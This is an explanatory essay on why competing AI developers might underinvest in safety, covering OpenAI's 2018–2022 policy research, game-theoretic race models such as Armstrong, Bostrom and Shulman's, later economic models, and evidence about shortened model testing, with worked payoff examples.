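# Cooperation among AI developers: the research and promises of company policy teams

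## The policy teams and the question they asked

Companies that build advanced AI systems, known as developers or "labs", compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Cooperation here means that they keep up an agreed level of work on safety while still competing over everything else. Between 2018 and 2022, policy researchers at these companies, above all at OpenAI in San Francisco, studied why competing developers might spend too little on safety and what could make them cooperate. OpenAI also made some promises about cooperation. All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and so before most of the investment in the industry.

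### The people

In April 2018, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) asked for norms to come before laws. He argued that if researchers, companies and officials agreed early on how to behave, their conventions could become "templates for law". By early 2019 Clark was policy director. The people working on policy with him included Amanda Askell, a philosopher; Miles Brundage, previously a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford; and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics.

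Askell, Brundage and Clark described how they divided the work in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. They gave it in February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that the company at first declined to release in full. Clark described himself as a translator who spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers, while Askell and Brundage produced the underlying ideas. Askell thought the field was turning from naming problems to looking for mechanisms that could solve them, and gave greater cooperation as an example. Brundage pointed out that other developers had held back results before. OpenAI differed in announcing the decision publicly and giving misuse as the reason, in the hope that other labs would adopt the practice as a norm.

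Much of the thinking came through the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman on a mathematical model of an AI race, published in 2016, and the OpenAI team built on it. Brundage thanks Bostrom and other colleagues at the institute in his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He first applied game theory to countries, in response to talk of an "AI arms race" between the United States and China, and then extended the analysis to companies with Askell and Hadfield. His contacts with the institute continued after he moved to OpenAI. Shulman commented on a draft of the team's 2019 paper, and a researcher from the institute wrote the policy section of Clark's newsletter, Import AI.

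Two meetings in 2019 show how far the subject had travelled. On 29 April Askell spoke at Harvard Law School, and the abstract in Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019) opens with the obvious objection: if competition makes companies cut corners on safety, why is this not a common sight in other private markets? (Her answer was that customers, courts and regulators normally punish it, and that for AI all three might be too weak.)

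The other meeting took place in San Francisco on 20 June, when the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, gathered about fifty people to discuss cooperation on advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, lists seven participants from the Future of Humanity Institute and its governance centre and three from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The only participant listed from OpenAI is Tasha McCauley, then a member of its board. No one who wrote the 2019 paper is on the list, so the meeting is better evidence that others shared the worry than of anything the team did. Much of the discussion concerned China. Brian Tse of Oxford proposed partnerships between individual Chinese and foreign labs, which he thought might survive tension between the governments. The report also quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who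 wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening".

The team split up. Clark co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, and AI for Good's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* lists him as Anthropic's head of public benefit. Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish, and that people are right to question policy ideas from industry, given the financial conflicts of interest. That concern also applies to the work from 2018 to 2022, including his own. His diagnosis was still nearly the same, that people assume others will cut corners and cannot check whether they do. He went on to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* lists as his current position.

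### The question

The team asked why competition might stop developers from building safer systems, even if most would prefer such systems, and what developers can do about it without waiting for a government.

Nobody pays much for a car without working brakes, as OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) observes, so a company that wants to sell cars will fit them. This incentive to make products safe can weaken when several companies are working on much the same product and each fears that another will reach the market first. Testing takes time, so a company may release a system before its own engineers have finished evaluating it and gamble that nothing goes badly wrong.

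In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) define responsible development as building AI whose risks most people would find tolerable, with acceptable evidence for the risk estimates. They believed that many AI companies wanted roughly this. But they mostly assumed that companies cared only about profit, which they did not find plausible, because it gave them something like a worst case to reason from. They also warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so.

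In 2019 there was hardly any regulation aimed at AI. Askell and colleagues expected good rules to be hard to write, because officials would need to understand the technology in detail. They also expected that companies could move to another country if they disliked the rules. They still saw a role for government and expected law to matter later, but they were asking what the industry could do in the meantime.

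### The vocabulary

The team's answers use a few terms from economics and from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

An externality is a harm or benefit to someone outside a deal. When a car's brakes fail, a pedestrian who had no part in buying the car can be hurt along with the driver. Askell and colleagues expected AI to produce many such harms. For example, a biased tool that a court buys to assess defendants harms the defendants. A seller who does not pay for a harm has less reason to prevent it.

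A first-mover advantage is what a company gains by arriving early. The first café opposite a new railway station gets the best corner, and commuters get used to going there. An early AI developer might secure scarce chips, data and researchers, along with customers who find it a nuisance to switch. The existence of such an advantage is the shakiest assumption in the 2019 paper, as its authors admit. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think they often do better than the leader. Companies have little reason to race if being first is worth little, and the paper covers only the more worrying cases, in which it is worth at least a moderate amount.

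In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. If one spectator at a football match stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is less comfortable and sees no better than before. Sometimes outsiders benefit, as when a price war hurts shops but helps their customers, which is why the law forbids shops to end it by fixing prices. But when developers compete by cutting safety work, they hurt the public as well as themselves.

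In this literature, a developer cooperates when it keeps up an agreed level of investment in safety and defects when it fails to. It can cooperate and still try to build a better product and win its rivals' customers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that "cooperate" and "defect" oversimplify, since safety spending comes in degrees and a company may defect without meaning to because it did not foresee what its neglect would lead to.

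Two classic games describe different reasons for failing to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose two neighbouring bakers would both like Sundays off. Each does better by opening, because he takes all the Sunday trade if the other closes and avoids losing customers if the other opens. So both open, share the trade they would have had anyway, and lose their Sundays. In the stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate provided the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who doubts his partner will settle for the hare. In this game the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other side, which reassurance can remove.

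Brundage thought the difference mattered a lot. Earlier work had implicitly treated an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but he argued that a race between countries might be closer to a stag hunt. Many parties can use the same software at once, so one side's gain need not be another's loss, and a country that falls behind might still be able to defend itself. He called the analysis far from conclusive. It is suggestive at best for companies, because they can go bankrupt and countries seldom do.

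Cooperation also depends on how often the players meet. A taxi driver who overcharges a tourist at the airport is playing a one-shot game, since the two will never see each other again. A local garage plays a repeated game with its regular customers, and if it cheats them today, it loses their business next year. Repetition makes cooperation easier because each side can build trust and punish a breach. Developers release systems year after year, which is encouraging. But Askell and colleagues noted that if progress became fast enough for one advance to settle the contest, the situation would be closer to a one-shot game.

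Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejects this framing. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from July 2025, he argues that too many developers do not want to slow down, because some do not believe in the risks and others may accept them. He expects that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it withdrew. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry.

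The logic is sound, because a developer that is content with the risk is getting what it wants and so is not trapped in a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues proposed to correct the mistaken belief that safety can be ignored, but that would not change what a company does if it already understands the danger and goes ahead anyway. It is less clear how many such companies exist. Karnofsky offers an insider's impression, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders. He is also talking about slowing down, which requires more of a company than keeping up its safety work. He agrees that real assurance would require the same rules for everyone.

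### Three kinds of cooperation

The proposals differ in whose agreement they need. Some need only the company's own, such as the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because no one else has to agree, a company can make such a promise quickly, but it is also largely left to judge for itself whether it has kept the promise.

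AI developers can agree to share safety research, use common tests or publish common principles, as three did in 2022. Each has to trust the others, and antitrust law limits what they can agree on, because it forbids agreements between competitors that harm competition.

A body that sets rules for many companies can have a wider effect. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up an institute that inspects plants and shares the results among their operators. Askell and colleagues cite it as more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and suggest this is because a government regulator backed the institute and could impose real penalties.

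OpenAI was not the first to take up the subject. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and civil-society groups, in 2016. The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 with the backing of many AI researchers, called on development teams to cooperate so as to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The main documents that followed are these:

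- April 2018: the OpenAI Charter, with its promise to stop competing with and assist a qualifying rival.
- July 2019: *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, on the conditions that favour cooperation between companies.
- April 2020: *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how developers can make claims that outsiders are able to check.
- June 2022: the joint recommendation of Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs on deploying language models.

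## How competition can push safety down

Askell and colleagues start from an ordinary market, where customers, courts and regulators make safety profitable. A company that plans to stay in business for decades also has a reputation to protect. If the market works well and everyone knows how dangerous each product is, these pressures should lead companies to spend about as much on safety as is best for society. The paper gives five reasons why these pressures may be weaker for AI.

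### Why the usual incentives may be weaker

Customers often cannot tell how safe an AI system is. A hospital that buys one is in much the same position as an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the software that helps fly the plane. Customers can wait to see which products fail, but waiting does little to protect them if an early failure is catastrophic or irreversible.

The developer may not know how risky its system is either. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and researchers understand only part of how these networks reach their decisions. Nobody can test every possible input. So an overconfident company may skip a precaution in good faith, and a regulator who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient.

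Much of the harm may be an externality, and some of it is hard to attribute to anyone. If AI-generated text makes people trust what they read online less, no single company is to blame. People not yet born cannot sue over harm that will affect them. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for a fiftieth of it at most, so it has little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds $10 billion.

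Regulation could fill these gaps, but Askell and colleagues expected it to be hard to get right. Regulators may lack expertise, companies may relocate to avoid the rules, and automated systems can cause harm before officials have time to react, as when trading programs crash a market. Askell and colleagues also warned that badly designed rules can discourage innovation and even increase the risk to the public.

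Their fifth reason, which they treat as a hypothesis, is that AI progress might come in sudden leaps. Suppose one company suddenly got ten years ahead of everyone else in software for attacking and defending computers. It could profit from that lead, perhaps by undermining its competitors, long before it had to worry about what customers thought. Courts act only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to pay for the damage. Checks before release would then matter more than penalties afterwards. They add that fast but steady progress could cause similar trouble.

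Even a monopolist could ignore harm to outsiders, so all of this can happen without a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the contest between developers as one part of the incentive to race, along with impatience for profit and the danger that falls on others. An agreement between developers, the kind of cooperation OpenAI's team had in mind, might end the contest, but it would not make them pay for harm to the public.

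### What a rival changes

A company certain to be first would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. If it has rivals, it can improve its chances of being first by cutting its testing, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, each has about the same chance as before, but a riskier system. In the worst case, the cuts continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

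The argument depends on a reward for being first, but latecomers often do well. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both possibilities in a model of two firms, each with a system that may turn out to be unsafe. A firm can release its system now and win a larger share of the market, or test it privately and release it later. If its rival has already released a similar system, the firm that waits also learns from the rival's experience.

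Whether firms release too early depends on how likely their systems are to be unsafe. At lower levels of risk, both may do so. As the risk rises, each prefers to let the other experiment, and they release later than would maximise their joint profit. At still higher levels neither releases early, which is also best for them jointly. The benefits of waiting therefore limit the race to lower levels of risk. The race is worse when the firms' technology is similar, because if one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, and a firm that waits will face a serious competitor. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which leaves out the irreversible accidents that particularly worried Askell and colleagues.

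The argument also depends on safety work contributing less to a developer's progress than other work would. This looks wrong for many everyday failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality. A chatbot that gives an airline's customers false information is both a hazard and a bad product, so fierce competition should raise spending on preventing many accidents. But the paper also argues that developers neglect research into possible catastrophes.

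Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found a similar split along the supply chain. Competing firms that build products on someone else's language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that provides the model may invest too little, because much of the benefit goes to others. OpenAI's team was studying cooperation among the model providers.

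A race to the bottom is most plausible for rare and severe dangers that customers neither see nor pay to avoid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven developers in the summer of 2025 for their readiness to manage extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic received the best grade, a D. The grades fit the theory of a race to the bottom, but they cannot show that competition caused the poor preparation, since a developer without rivals might have prepared just as badly.

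Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the usual incentives for safety, which are stronger in established industries and which the industry's own rules reinforce. Competition may still push companies down to the minimum level of safety, but most people find that minimum acceptable.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, contrast AI with vaccines. A vaccine developer has to show the authorities that it followed the safety procedures before it earns anything, so it can lose its reward by skipping tests. An AI developer can in most cases simply release its system, so skipping tests can bring its reward sooner. However, one of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial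 Intelligence* (2026) had seen the same behaviour in the car and chemical industries, and suspected that the pressures would be stronger in AI.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that OpenAI's team built on. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

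A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. For companies, e could represent the money and influence they would lose by coming second.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). The paper states the leader's safety level without the algebra, which is short. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be below s − D. That is also its chance of success, so winning is worth less than s − D to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at s(1 − e). It has no reason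 to overtake as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. With e = 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team values staying behind at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and it could win only by lowering its own safety below 0.2, so it gains nothing by trying. With e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the leader kept its safety at 0.4, the second team would overtake it, because that team would prefer a slightly less than 20% chance of success to letting its rival win. With e at 0.2 or below, the leader can choose complete safety.

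In this model, a race is safer when one developer has a lead, and most dangerous when it is close and the developers are bitter rivals. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which builds on the same line of work, subsidising the most careful developer does not reliably make a race safer when the developers differ little in how much they care about safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table below applies their formulas to teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Safety ranges only from 0 to 1, so capability matters more here than reducing safety.

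| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

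More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. A team that knows neither can plan only for the average case, so it does not take the extreme risks that a bad position would otherwise encourage. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own, but this order can reverse under other conditions. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore any agreement to end the race.

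The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which few people believe about real developers, and even a tiny lead in the score decides the race. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post about a simple two-player race, attributes the result that safety suffers to unrealistic assumptions. A real developer that cuts its testing by a day only slightly improves its chance of being first, so it has less reason to accept the added risk. The model is still useful for showing the direction of effects: close races and high stakes push a leader to take fewer precautions.

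### Races without a finish line

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the contest ends when one team wins. Askell and colleagues thought AI development might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. They expected competitive pressure to remain in such a race, especially if the gaps between companies were small.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled a race of this kind. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change their minds at any time. Safety research and institutions advance on their own at a steady but slower rate. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less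 as its rival's does.

The outcome depends on how the danger compares with what each firm gains when both race instead of keeping pace with safety, and with the larger amount a firm gains by racing when its rival races anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Each firm then gains 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 if both race, and a firm that slows down alone gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1.

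If the danger, measured on the same scale, is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above 1, permanent racing is unstable because a firm would gain by slowing down even on its own. In between, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. Restraint can last in this middle range if each firm expects the other to respond to what it does. But restraint has to start early enough, because once safety has fallen far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting and so keeps racing.

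In this model, faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, the two thresholds in the example drop to 0.1 and 0.2. But the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. The public has more to lose, so it would want restraint in many cases where the firms would rather race.

Developers often use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh found that, over part of the range, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Openness about capabilities therefore makes cooperation easier, while in the older model it made disaster more likely. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk, while firms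 that meet repeatedly can use what they learn to respond to a breach.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race for a single prize in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative even for the firms themselves, but they still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions.

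They also found that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Karnofsky expects nearly the opposite, that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out. They disagree because the model assumes that all competitors fear the catastrophe, so each can be more careful when a rival slows down. A developer that does not believe in the danger would use the opportunity to get ahead.

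### When rules and promises help

Even when a race is dangerous, some rules against it may not help. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation improves the outcome. In their model, teams repeatedly choose between a safe course and an unsafe one, which is cheaper and faster but may lead to a setback that wipes out a team's winnings. Over time, teams copy whichever behavior has earned the most.

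Suppose the prize is near and an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the chance of a setback is below 33%, the teams do better if all are unsafe, because they progress 1.5 times as fast and keep their winnings more than two-thirds of the time, which is the break-even point (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). If the chance of a setback is above 78%, they choose safety on their own. Between those values, they would all be better off being safe but drift into being unsafe, and regulation helps only in this range. Adding teams widens the range, because one unsafe team can beat a group of safe ones. If the prize is far off, the income along the way matters more, and teams usually choose safety.

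Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff to the teams, so harm to the public counts for little or nothing. People outside the race would want precautions at far lower odds of disaster, so it would be a mistake to base policy on the 33% figure. The more useful lesson is that a regulator has to know how risky a technology is to choose the right rule, but nobody knows the risk early on.

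The 2021 paper by Han and colleagues proposes a way to avoid this problem. Teams may promise one another to act safely, and only those that break their promise are penalised, by being slowed down. A team that makes no promise may take any risks, but most teams willing to promise are careful only with partners that have promised too. In simulations, this reduced unsafe conduct in the middle range and left teams free to take risks where the danger was low. It worked less well when punishing a cheat harmed the punisher nearly as much as the cheat, because teams that broke their promises could then survive.

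Most company promises don't meet these conditions. In the simulations, the other side always finds out about a breach and can respond. The results are therefore no reason to expect a published commitment to change much if no one can check or enforce it.

Whether better safety technology makes AI safer may depend on the rules. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, lets users explore why with its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which is based on a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues. Researchers might find a cheap way to make many systems, though not all, act according to human values, and every developer might learn to use it. Each developer could then take the benefit as extra safety, or build a more powerful system and run much the same risk as before, like a driver who gets better brakes and drives faster. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI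 Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

Trager's result is less optimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at its own rate and lowers the reward for racing, while in Trager's model the developers decide what to do with the improvement. Real safety research probably combines elements of both models.

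### Whether talk of a race can create one

In several of these models, developers race because they expect others to. Both racing and restraint are possible in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range and in part of the range in Choi and colleagues' model, where firms may release early simply for fear of missing out. Developers' beliefs about one another, even mistaken ones, can then decide which outcome they get. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the similar point that believing in rewards for being first shapes what companies do, whether or not the belief is accurate.

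*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, among work warning that race rhetoric can undermine cooperation on responsible development. Han and colleagues also thought that talk of a race, and of how near AGI is, might strongly affect how the race goes, but they left it out of their 2019 model.

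The warning applies to the models themselves, since a developer that reads them may conclude that its rivals are about to cut corners. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the danger to the firms is low enough, they race whatever anyone says because racing benefits them. Calmer language can therefore help only where restraint was already possible.

### What people and companies have done

Fernández Domingos and Han observe that direct evidence about technology races is still limited, so they recruited 338 people online and paired them to play rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and the player who got furthest won a prize. But winners were more likely to lose everything the more often they had chosen Unsafe, with the risk reaching up to 10%, 60%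 or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, in a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another.

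These findings fit the idea that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to the next, but they are exploratory. The game also rewarded unsafe choices in every round, so its design assumed much of what is in dispute. Those choices could not hurt anyone outside the game, and the players had no regulators, lawyers or worried employees to answer to.

In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" inside the company after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from other planned products. This shows that a rival's success can quickly change a company's priorities, but not that safety testing suffered as a result.

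In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

This is fairly good evidence that testing became shorter at one leading developer, but weaker evidence that it became worse. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, and a small update to an existing model may need less testing than a new one. But some dangerous abilities emerge only after long testing, and automation does not obviously help find those. To attribute the change to competition, one would need to know which checks the testers dropped and whether they had the least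 time when a rival was about to release something.

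## When cooperating is in a developer's own interest

A developer that prefers not to cut its safety work must still decide what to do if its rivals might cut theirs. Askell and colleagues treat this as a game between two developers, each of which either cooperates, by maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, or defects. The letters below stand for how much one developer values each of the four possible outcomes.

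| | Its rival cooperates | Its rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | a | b |
| **It defects** | c | d |

Its trust, p, is the probability it gives to its rival's cooperating. If it cooperates, it gets a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. If it defects, it gets c or d with the same probabilities. So it does better to cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The developer estimates all five quantities itself. A government could therefore change the developer's decision by changing the facts, for example by rewarding careful work, and a researcher could change it by correcting a false belief the developer holds about those facts.

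The paper's five factors each move one letter in the direction that favours cooperation:

| Factor | What moves | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | It is more confident that its rival will cooperate |
| Shared upside | a rises | It gains more if both are careful |
| Low exposure | b rises | It loses less if it is careful and its rival is not |
| Low advantage | c falls | It gains less by cutting corners while its rival is careful |
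| Shared downside | d falls | It gets less if both cut corners |

Footnote 43 of the paper mistakenly swaps b and c for the first developer. It says a higher c and a lower b strengthen the incentive to cooperate, which would mean that developers become more careful as the payoff from cheating rises. The paper's table and main text are consistent with the inequality above. The footnote would be correct for the second developer, because b and c switch roles for that player, which may explain the mistake.

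The ordinary incentives for safety change the same four payoffs. Liability and fines lower c and d, the payoffs for being careless, because a careless developer may have to pay damages or a fine whether or not its rival was careless too. Customers also lower c and d when they pay less for unsafe products, and they raise a and b, the payoffs for being safe, when they pay more for safe ones.

### A worked example

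Suppose that a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. If its rival cooperates, a developer gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If its rival defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When the rival cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of 3p and defecting has an expected value of 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is larger whatever p is.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. With these numbers, trust slightly strengthens the incentive to defect, because defecting beats cooperating by p + 1, which grows as the developer becomes surer that its rival will be careful. Askell and colleagues say that trust strengthens the incentive to cooperate except in games where each side wants to do the opposite of the other,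 but they should also have excepted dilemmas like this one.

Now suppose a liability law cuts c to 2. (It would probably lower d as well, but leaving d at 1 keeps the sums simple.) Cooperating is still worth 3p, but defecting is worth only 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when p exceeds 1/2. If customers also reward a careful developer whose rival is careless, so that b rises to 0.5, cooperating is worth 2.5p + 0.5 and the threshold falls to 1/3.

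To find the threshold in general, rearrange the inequality:

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b).

On the left is what the developer gains by cooperating with a cooperative rival, and on the right is what it loses by cooperating with one that defects, each weighted by its probability. If a exceeds c and d exceeds b, cooperation pays when

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

These two conditions describe a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. In the original example, c exceeds a, so there is no threshold to reach.

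The paper implies, but does not state, that trust alone does not make cooperation a developer's best choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Unless the payoffs change so that a is greater than c, a developer does best by betraying even a rival it trusts completely. A promise to be careful can reassure a rival in a stag hunt, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believes the promise learns only that it can safely take advantage.

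Changing b or d is not enough to make both developers cooperate. Suppose c stays at 5, but carelessness on both sides becomes so dangerous that d falls to −2. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 7p − 2, so the developer cooperates only if p is *below* 1/2. It is careful when it expects its rival to be careless, like a driver who swerves because the oncoming car probably won't. Askell and colleagues set aside this kind of game.

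In the original example, each developer gets 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate, a gain of 2. Askell and colleagues call such a gain the cooperation surplus, and argue that companies should be willing to pay for arrangements that help them get it. If a monitoring scheme raised the chance of mutual cooperation, instead of mutual defection, by 25 percentage points, it would be worth up to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to each developer.

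The surplus from cooperation may be divided unevenly. Suppose a market leader gets 4 and its rival gets 1 when both defect, while each would get 3 if both cooperated. Cooperation would raise their combined payoff from 5 to 6, but the leader would lose 1. The paper notes that bargaining can help in such a case if one side can compensate the other. Here the rival would have to give the leader more than 1.

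### Playing more than once

To see how much repetition helps, suppose two developers play the original dilemma repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, so they play five rounds on average. One developer follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means it cooperates until its rival defects and always defects after that. A rival that always cooperates can expect a total payoff of 5 × 3 = 15. A rival that always defects can expect 5 + (4 × 1) = 9, because it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

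More generally, if w is the chance of another round, cooperating with a grim-trigger player pays when

w > (c − a) / (c − d),

which is 1/2 in this example. A promise of future business can therefore do what trust alone could not.

Trust still matters, because the rival may always defect. Against such a rival, a grim-trigger player gets nothing in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 in all, while a player that defects throughout gets 5. So the choice between grim trigger and constant defection has its own matrix, with a = 15, b = 4, c = 9 and d = 5. This is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/7. Askell and colleagues also say, without the arithmetic, that the chance of reward and retaliation can turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt.

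The trust needed falls quickly as the future becomes more secure:

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Trust needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 2 or fewer | No level is enough |
| 60% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 14% |
| 90% | 10 | 6% |

Very fast AI progress could push developers towards the top of this table. If each advance had a 60% chance of settling the contest for good, the chance of another round would be only 40%, and a developer would have too little future business to lose. More frequent releases should help, because companies that release a model every month interact more often than companies that release one every year. But fast progress becomes a problem if one advance can give a developer a lead that others can never close, or if a developer can benefit from a breach before anyone can respond.

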